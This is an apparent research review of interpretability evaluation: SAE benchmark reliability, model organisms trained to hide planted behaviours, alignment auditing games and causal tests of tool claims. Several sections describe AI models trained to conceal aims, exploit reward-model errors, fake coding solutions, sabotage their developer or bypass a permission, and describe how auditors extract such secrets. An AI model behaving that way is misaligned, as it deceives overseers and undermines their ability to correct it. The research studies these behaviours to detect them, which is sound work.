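Researchers have to use indirect scores on language models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected eight kinds of score and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The scores include description scores, sparse probing, absorption and RAVEL's edits to city facts. Loss recovered, another of the scores, measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activation. An unlearning score measures whether suppressing latents can remove knowledge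 of biology without harming other knowledge.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. For example, researchers train a probe to tell doctors from nurses on texts in which all the doctors are men and all the nurses are women. They then set the N latents most associated with gender to zero and test the probe on balanced texts:

SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

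Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several classes, such as professions. Researchers remove the N latents that matter most to one probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the others.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight scores at typical levels of sparsity, despite slightly worse reconstructions. For most other designs, a larger dictionary improved reconstructions and description scores but made absorption and SCR worse.

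In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked such scores against planted features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and added four controls. Two had random weights, and one of these also had a realistic number of active latents. The third had a shuffled decoder, so its latents activated at the right times but added the wrong directions. The fourth was a perfect SAE made from the 4,096 most common true features.

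Sparse probing, TPP and SCR all have equivalents for planted features. For example, a probe can test whether feature 1,347 is present, and TPP can use four children of the same parent instead of four professions. Description scores and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin couldn't test them this way. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. A value of 1 means the score ranks the SAEs in the same order as true recovery does. The columns give the number of latents used for probing, then the number removed for TPP and SCR.

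| Score | 1 or 10 latents | 4 or 100 latents | 16 or 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single common features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked recovery reasonably well. But with 16 latents, almost every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The score therefore can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones.

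At its standard setting of ten latents, TPP was unrelated to MCC and had a correlation of −0.69 with F1. It correlated better with MCC on rare features, which the SAEs were not expected to have learned. SCR looked acceptable with ten latents, but with 500 it gave worse SAEs higher scores. Even with ten latents, the perfect SAE had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Chanin also changed the generator. SCR's correlation with MCC at the standard setting was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more, 0.30 when features were half as common, and −0.10 when they were 1.5 times as common. Each figure is very imprecise because it comes from only five trained SAEs, but together they are a reason not to rely on a correlation from a single generator.

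### Checking the scores on a language model

A tester can also plant a fault in an SAE for a real model. The model's true features are still unknown, but a score ought to fall when someone deliberately breaks the SAE. Chanin did this with a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Sparse probing | Descriptions | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
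| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder had no clear effect on the scores for sparse probing or descriptions, because both use only when latents are active. A high score on either is therefore no evidence that adding or removing a latent would change the intended property. The RAVEL and SCR scores fell clearly. The TPP score also fell, but by only about one and a half times its standard deviation for the original SAE.

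So SCR can detect a completely broken SAE, even though it is unreliable for ranking working ones. TPP and SCR scores also tended to fall as SAEs trained on Gemma activations. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell for all four SAEs that Chanin followed through training. Since training should improve an SAE, at least on average, this supports the synthetic results without relying on planted features.

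The size of a difference also matters, because scores vary with the random seed. Chanin repeated the tests on one SAE with different seeds, and the results implied that two single scores for SCR with 500 latents should differ by about 0.09 before anyone treats the gap as real. A gap of 0.008 was enough for a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five, which Chanin found the most reliable of the scores tested. Only seven of 34 measures could confidently detect any difference among four closely related Matryoshka variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

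These results are consistent with SAEBench's main finding. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the most planted features, and in SAEBench they also did well on sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption. But a small lead on SCR or TPP is poor evidence that one SAE is better than another. Sparse probing is better supported, although its link to true feature recovery on a language model is still inferred from synthetic data.

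### Are real features like planted ones?

That inference assumes that real features resemble the planted ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers.

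Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one feature at a time, in a named model, at a named layer and on named data. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

average over x of loss(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation for input x, y(x) is the correct label, and ε is an error limit chosen in advance. The choice of feature can decide the result. In Othello-GPT, linear probes for black and white discs were only 62% to 75% accurate, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

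Some features need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, as the modular addition networks do with numbers. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation can split it into two independent parts, or into two parts that never occur together. By contrast, latitude and longitude might be two separate features, because knowing one may not help much in predicting the other.

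To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 also has the circles but can hardly do either task, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

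An SAE can reconstruct the circle without representing it as a single feature. The penalty on active latents favours a separate latent for each part of the circle, so one latent might detect Monday and another Tuesday. Both labels could be correct without showing that the model uses the order of the days to calculate. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping latents with similar directions. On a perfect circle, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, far above the typical overlap of 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, which has no circular features.

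It isn't clear how common such features are. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents on a measure of irreducibility, and the researchers could interpret few of the other groups. Such features may be rare, or the method may miss them.

### Predictions from the sparse, linear assumption

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the assumption behind planted features, that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, or dictionary. They prove that if the features occur in enough different combinations, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active features. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features.

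They also prove that an SAE with too few latents can still recover the most common features. For an SAE with m latents, the guarantee covers every feature i for which

p_i ≥ C · (p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + …)

where p is how often a feature is present, the features on the right are those outside the m most common, and C is a constant. This is a demanding condition. In SynthSAEBench, the features outside the 4,096 most common have frequencies that add up to at least 6, so the guarantee would cover nothing there unless C were very small. In their simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

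The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector:

- Many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents did.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for PCA.
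- A large enough SAE should recover both general and specific features. On average, recovery was best in the two largest sizes at every level of three hierarchies, which covered word beginnings, places and species.

The third result concerns absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found to be worse in wider SAEs. In one of the embedding models, the latent for words beginning with "a" also got worse as SAEs grew, but recovered at the largest sizes. When Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents in the smaller SAEs, the dip disappeared. Absorption may therefore be partly due to SAEs having too few latents or too few active at once. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested this on the residual stream of a language model, where Chanin and colleagues found the problem.

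These predictions could have failed, so they are better evidence than a list of features that happen to be linear, but they don't rule out circles. Peng and colleagues argue that features that often occur together can produce curved shapes even if each has its own unrelated direction, and small sets of their SAE features reproduced such shapes for dates and colours. A list of directions can therefore describe the same points as a circle. But Mistral's answers depended on the angle, so a tool that reported seven unrelated day features would leave out part of how the model calculates.

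### When the generator already reflects the real results

SynthSAEBench was built when much of what SAEs do on language models was already known. It includes a hierarchy because SAEs have trouble with hierarchical features, and correlations because SAEs mix features that occur together. The scores of Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on SAEBench were also known beforehand. When the synthetic data reproduce a pattern seen on language models, they show that sparse linear features with these properties are enough to cause it, though language models could still produce it in some other way.

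The pattern doesn't seem to depend on one choice of settings. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy, Matryoshka SAEs generally stayed ahead on recovery and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction. But when feature strengths varied widely, the standard SAE design had the best MCC. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so it is unclear which settings are realistic.

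Agreement between synthetic data and language models would be stronger evidence if researchers used the synthetic data to predict a language model result they had not yet seen. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suggest building synthetic models on different assumptions about features and checking which ones make SAEs behave most like they do on language models. If SAE designs ranked the same way on data full of circular features, their ranking on language models would not be evidence that real features are single directions.

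## What do planted behaviours show about a tool?

Testers can check an SAE's directions against features planted in synthetic activations, but those activations contain no aims or secrets. To test tools on aims and secrets, researchers train a language model to behave unusually and to hide the behaviour. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

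In an auditing game, an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour tries to find it. The investigator can be a person or another language model, and usually has at least a chat with the model. A judge compares the investigator's guesses with the researchers' record of what they trained. A tool's value is its uplift:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

The subtraction matters because some planted behaviours are obvious after a short conversation.

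### A hidden objective

Marks and colleagues ran an early version of this game in 2025. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters, make systematic errors. The researchers trained their model to exploit such errors and not to admit it. Three of four human teams found this hidden behaviour, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

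A person can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent won 13% of the time, often because it stuck to an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. Winning depended largely on interpretability tools and a search through the training data. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it may win less often on a new one.

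The result also depends on what counts as the secret. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. Adding these weights to a new model makes it describe its own habits. On a replica of the model with the hidden objective, the method revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the extra weights. But the replica never stated that it was aiming for high reward-model scores, so the method partly succeeded if the secret was the model's habits and failed if it was the aim behind them.

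### Models that keep a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) uses models with simpler secrets. One kind gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never writes it. Another follows an instruction encoded in Base64 without revealing it. A third answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.

The investigator was a small language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It received one exchange with the model being tested and the output of a tool. One of the tools was the logit lens, which applies the tested model's final matrix to an activation from a middle layer to see which tokens the model would predict from there. Another listed the most informative SAE latents.

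These tools raised the success rate on ordinary questions in most settings. They gave almost no benefit when applied to the model before the secret was planted, so the useful information came from the secret. Lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of SAE latents, as one would expect when the secret is a single word.

When the investigator asked for the secret directly, the best method was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This doesn't use the model's internals. It and a similar method, in which the model writes the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. The logit lens and SAEs helped less, and almost nothing worked for the secret word. A model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so its activations during a refusal may not contain the secret.

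Secret words are also a convenient test for verbalisers, because the word doesn't appear in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers, without retraining them, to twelve models with secret words. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Recovering the surrounding text can't fully explain this, although a verbaliser might still infer the word from hints in that text.

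### AuditBench: 56 models and one investigator

AuditBench covers behaviours closer to those that worry safety researchers. Its 14 behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible coding problems. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways: with chat transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour, or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

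They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only examples of good concealment, while a method called KTO also used confessions as examples to avoid. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It writes 25,000 tokens of investigation and then lists ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool. Some of the average success rates were:

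| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that generates many varied prompts for the method and returns all the results. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations while it generates text. Here, the direction is derived from the difference between honest and deceptive answers. Activation oracles and steering with a direction derived from confessions each did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and SAEs helped little on any type of model.

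The uplift from tools that use the model's internals depended on how the researchers had made the model:

| How they planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average uplift of five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | SFT | Within 1 point of zero |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

Someone who tested only the first type of model would have concluded that these tools help. On the last type, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

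Which methods worked best also depended on how the model was trained. Text completion with a helper succeeded on 86.6% of runs with document-trained SFT models, but its advantage was much smaller on models trained with transcripts. This is unsurprising, since a model trained on thousands of documents about its planted behaviour may produce another one when asked to continue a text. The results therefore don't show that prompting is better than interpretability in general, because the way a behaviour is planted can help either kind of tool.

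Shenoy and colleagues report a 59% success rate for their adapter on AuditBench. Their next-best tool scored 53%, not the 58.0% above, so the two sets of results probably come from different versions of the models and shouldn't be ranked together. Sheshadri and colleagues did retrain their KTO models after finding that about 11% of the training pairs had mistakenly taught the models to continue a reply by inventing the user's next message. The planted behaviour was recorded correctly, but the models had also learned this unintended one.

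### Good evidence that an agent doesn't use

A tool can provide the right clue without helping the agent that is investigating the model. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure how useful a tool's output was on its own, they gave it to a classifier, which either guessed the behaviour or judged whether the output was strong evidence for it. They compared those results with the agent's success and found three causes of the gap.

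Agents often ignored a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, they never tried it.

Agents also followed distracting evidence. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and agents spent their time investigating these. Agents with Petri's transcripts asked the model roughly a third as many questions as agents without them, and missed behaviours that ordinary chat would have revealed.

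Finally, agents failed to turn a clue into the right guess. On the model that fakes solutions to coding problems, SAE latents pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check whether the model was writing the expected test results into its programs.

SAEs did help in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. A low score on AuditBench may therefore reflect the investigator's skill, and a stronger agent might get more from the same output. The score still matters to anyone planning to use the tool in an audit, because a clue helps only if the investigator uses it.

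### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that many planted behaviours are unrealistically easy to detect. They ran the model before and after the extra training on 10,000 unrelated web texts, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five positions:

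δ_j = average over texts of [h_after(j) − h_before(j)]

One model's extra training consisted of documents with false facts about baking cakes. Even when the average difference was measured on texts unrelated to cakes, Patchscopes turned it into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations, the model inserted baking instructions into answers to unrelated questions.

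The tests covered 33 models with planted facts, secret words and other behaviours. An agent that received these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. The best agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The scores for details were 30% with the results and 1% without them. When the agent with the results couldn't send any prompts, it still identified the general subject for 82% of the models.

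The likely explanation is overfitting. Every document in the extra training is about cakes, so the model can reduce its training loss by representing "cakes" all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each activation along δ with the original model's value. Predictions on the planted documents got worse in all three models. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of the three, which suggests the constant signal had been making them worse there.

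A tool can look better than it is because, to pass the test, it only has to detect a subject that the model now represents on every input. It doesn't have to find when the false facts affect an answer, or which part of the model stores them. Ordinary training data don't share a single subject, and the researchers found little or no trace of this kind after broad chat training. A tool could therefore do very well on the cake model and still miss a habit that a model learned from a few examples among millions.

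Mixing unrelated text into the extra training weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents no longer identified the subject on average in any of the settings tested, though some models also learned the false facts less well. Cywiński and colleagues had met the same problem in an earlier draft, where training only on the secret-word conversations made the internal tools unrealistically effective. They then retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat.

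### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked how much a tool's score depends on the training method when the behaviour stays the same. They planted three harmless quirks in OLMo2-1B, a small model whose training data are public, and repeated the work with Gemma 3 1B. They used seven training methods:

- chat transcripts that show the quirk, with and without unrelated data
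- documents that express it indirectly, with and without unrelated data
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely, with and without unrelated data
- integrated DPO, in which the researchers repeated part of OLMo's original training with some of the data changed to favour the quirk

A stronger quirk might be easier to find, so they adjusted the training until the variants showed it about equally often. On OLMo, the share of relevant prompts that produced the quirk was:

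| Quirk | Before training | Main variants |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about baking cakes | 3.2% | 23.4% to 30.6% |
| Preference for Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2% to 14.5% |
| Mentioning submarines in military contexts | 20.7% | 74.9% to 80.5% |

Except for the OLMo cake models trained on documents, every variant showed its quirk at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's. That is a close match for the submarine quirk but a looser one for Italian food, where the strongest variant shows the quirk more than one and a half times as often as the weakest.

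The researchers applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which adjusts the logit lens for changes between layers. They used each tool to compare the trained model with an earlier version. SAEs gave too little signal to include in the main results.

Scores varied widely between variants with the same quirk. The training method that made a quirk easiest to find differed between quirks, and changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking of the methods. Chance probably doesn't explain the variation, because changing the order of the training data made little difference in the one family where Szablewski and colleagues tested it, but that family was the cake models, where the tools found little anyway.

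Mixing unrelated data into the training data had no consistent effect on the activation oracles' accuracy. In eight comparisons on OLMo, accuracy clearly fell in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four. This differs from the results of Minder and colleagues, and means that a tester can't assume a model trained on mixed data is a harder test.

Integrated training usually gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering. The researchers also made 96 further models by distillation, in which a model that has never had the quirk learns from another model's answers. These students were often harder still:

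| Models | Average accuracy of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Students of directly trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained models | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained models | 21.7% |
| Students of models with separate DPO | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO models | 4.8% |

Integrated training matters because undesirable habits in real models arise among a lot of other training data, not in a separate step about one subject. But it requires the original data and a lot of computing. Distillation takes much less computing. It may have its effect because the student learns the quirk from another model's normal answers and is never trained on the oddly uniform texts that planted it.

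However, nobody knows how easily the same tools would detect a naturally acquired quirk, so the 4.8% from the harder test may be as unrepresentative as the 41.1%. The quirks are also harmless, and the models are tiny by current standards. The study does show that an activation oracle's success on one model organism is weak evidence about its success on another with the same quirk. The researchers recommend testing every tool on models made in many different ways.

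### Damage can also hide a behaviour

Poor training can make a planted behaviour harder or easier to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checking whether the model still has its general knowledge, chats normally, reasons in its usual style and has normal activations on unrelated text.

Many released models fail some of these checks. Some Pando models were trained to answer only "yes" or "no", and these gave no reasons even when asked. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with DPO, which restored much of what they had lost. The logit lens's scores improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most. Across 19 models from the Lottery, its scores were also higher on models with more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

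These are correlations, and they don't always have the same sign. In a new set of medical models with planted biases, the Jacobian lens revealed more about models with a racial bias when they had kept more medical knowledge, but less about models with a gender bias when they were better at chatting. So a tester can't correct a score by assuming that damage lowers it.

Wang and colleagues do offer a way to reduce the damage. They average the trained weights with the original ones:

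W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_trained

In one medical model, q = 0.8 left the bias as strong as before and brought the model closer to normal on the other checks. At q = 0.6 the bias became too weak. The researchers advise against adding chat data by default, because in all six of their comparisons it made the model's reasoning less like the original's. Their medical models had almost no readable traces to begin with, so the extra data had nothing to fix. Minder and colleagues, whose models had strong traces, recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible.

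### The case for planted behaviours

Planted behaviours provide the only setting close to alignment in which the tester knows for certain what hidden behaviour a model has. If an investigator finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, the model may be fine or the investigator may have missed something. With planted behaviours, the tester can count the misses. For example, an agent that Anthropic built to look for problems in Claude 4 found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

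The same approach can test a whole audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person and an automated agent three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so we can infer little from this result about a model that conceals its aims. But an audit that failed this test would clearly have been inadequate.

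The known answer covers only what the researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the habits Llama already had, so an investigator could find a real problem and get no credit for it. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones.

Shenoy and colleagues came closer to the natural case, in which a habit from ordinary training is already part of the original model. They treated two AuditBench models as originals and trained a new adapter on each, without using the AuditBench behaviour as a training example. With the adapter, the models described the behaviour in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the behaviour after training the adapter. Without an adapter, the rate was zero. The method therefore still worked on a behaviour that was part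 of the original model, but much less often.

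## How do tools do on behaviour nobody planted?

When an ordinary model does something odd, testers have no training record to check an explanation against. But if the explanation is that part of the prompt caused the behaviour, they can change that part, run the model again and see whether the behaviour stops. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of experiment and used the results to test interpretability tools.

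### How CHIVE produces its labels

They call their system CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer.
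3. Opus then runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and another model uses the same yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support Opus's explanation. The researchers keep investigations that score at least 8.

Each investigation supplies up to four claims. A claim states that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Its label depends on the measured change:

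change = |rate after the edit − rate before the edit|

The claim counts as true if the rate changes by at least 50 points and false if it changes by at most 15. The researchers leave out changes in between because, with 30 answers per prompt, chance can easily shift a rate by ten points. The false claims are also plausible, since Opus judged each of those edits worth trying.

In the case of the random-number function, the code was `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B usually stated that the range was 2 to 9. Renaming the parameters almost eliminated the error, and Opus also tried other edits:

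| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error | Change in points | Label for a claim about this edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – | – |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 | True |
| Only "max" becomes "a" | 17% | −70 | True |
| Only "min" becomes "offset" | 7% | −80 | True |
| The names become "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 | Left out |
| A comment explains what the parameters do | 73% | −13 | False |
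| The function appears without the surrounding code | 93% | +7 | False |
| The user asks Gemma to find bugs | 43% | −43 | Left out |

The error therefore depends mostly on both names appearing together. Gemma still made the mistake in most answers, even with the explanatory comment.

Some experiments make poor test questions because an edit can change several things at once, or its effect can depend on the exact wording. The researchers filtered out these cases, along with claims whose causes were vague, such as a mixture of story elements that leads to a certain character name. After filtering and balancing, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained for Gemma and 1,497 of 4,041 for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

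### Tools against a reader of the transcript

Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which claims were true. In the baseline it received only the transcript, the behaviour, how often it occurred and the proposed edit. In each of the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to one tool. With an activation oracle, it could ask about a stretch of the transcript. With a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE, it could choose up to 32 tokens per call. For each token, the autoencoder returned a description and the SAE returned the 15 most active latents. The researchers chose these tools because they had helped in earlier auditing games.

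The score is AUROC, for which chance is 0.5. The researchers repeated the test on Gemma with two other predictors:

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

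No tool improved on the transcript, and two made Gemini clearly worse. On Qwen3-8B, the baseline scored about 0.81, and no tool beat it.

The researchers tried to rule out poor use of the tools as the reason. They varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the tokens per call from 16 to 64. The change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the autoencoder's descriptions of every token at once. None of this helped, and neither did restoring the claims they had filtered out.

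When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the baseline rose to 0.87 and the tools did not improve on it. The high baseline might have left little room for improvement, but the tools also failed to help on the 933 claims where the baseline was unsure and scored only 0.78.

### Why the tools didn't help

The tools did change the predictor's answers, sometimes for good reasons. For the random-number function, the autoencoder's description included "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. In another case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The transcript-only predictor attributed this explanation to the surrounding code. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation throughout but nothing specific to the surrounding code, so the predictor given those descriptions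 correctly predicted that Gemma would give the same explanation without that code.

Other descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked Gemma about goals on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name was a default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. Because the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, the predictor inferred that Gemma had come up with the name itself and that changing the default would have no effect. The predictor had traced the name to its source when given only the transcript.

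Karvonen and colleagues then checked how often the autoencoder's descriptions stated the cause outright. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, they found such a statement for only three (0.6%). The rate rose to 1.2% when they checked every token in the transcript instead of only those the predictor chose.

Vaguer clues were common, appearing for 47% of these true claims and 30% of the false ones. Used alone, they predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

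When no cause was stated, the predictor tended to answer that an edit wouldn't matter. The autoencoder lowered the predictor's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the overall score doesn't show the shift in the predictor's answers.

These findings suggest why the same tools had done better on planted behaviours. A model with a secret word may represent that word even when it appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can find it by listing the concepts in the activations and picking the one that doesn't belong. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually visible in the text. The investigator can already see the parameter names in the prompt and the wrong range in the answer, so a tool that only reports both doesn't help to establish whether one caused the other.

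The activations may not contain that information, in which case researchers would need to study the weights or the circuit. Or the activations may contain it in a form that current tools miss. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because all three tools read activations.

### What the result means for questions nobody can check

The predictors could only read activations, so the result is not evidence about whether steering or patching is useful. The highest achievable score is also unclear, since some effects may be impossible to predict.

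The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own answers, and it scored 0.015 higher than Opus 4.8 on the unfiltered claims, so there was some room for improvement there. Qwen doesn't seem to have used special access to its own internals, because a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen did just as well.

CHIVE tests a skill that has no direct use, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. The researchers defend it as a proxy for the cases where interpretability tools matter most, when nobody can check their output. One example is a model that may suspect it is being tested but doesn't mention it. A test with known answers can't use those cases, but it can include the same kind of task, finding what caused an unusual behaviour. Better results on CHIVE would give people more reason to trust a tool elsewhere, and failure on causes that are easy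 to check is a bad sign for harder ones.

How bad a sign this is depends on how similar CHIVE's behaviours are to ones like writing code to fool a grader. In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which could make the behaviour easier for tools to detect.

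Anthropic also uses these tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, where the claims are often about what a model believes. For example, one claim is that a model regarded its bypass of a permission as legitimate. A tool might detect such a belief even if it can't identify causes. But the finding is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it believed that doing so was illegitimate, which is again a causal claim. The researchers conclude that such claims should count only as suggestive evidence until someone tests them by intervening. They also recommend stating what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone, which most of these case studies don't do.

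People often defend the tools as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, Claude answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training examples. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, each model named the cause in its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so the wording may have helped. Someone also had to notice each behaviour first, and the researchers accept that tools may be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts.

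### Facts that a model is trained to suppress

CHIVE tests whether tools can explain a model's behaviour, but tools can also be tested on whether they reveal something a model conceals. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models that often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. Developers trained the models to do this deliberately, but not for the purpose of testing interpretability tools.

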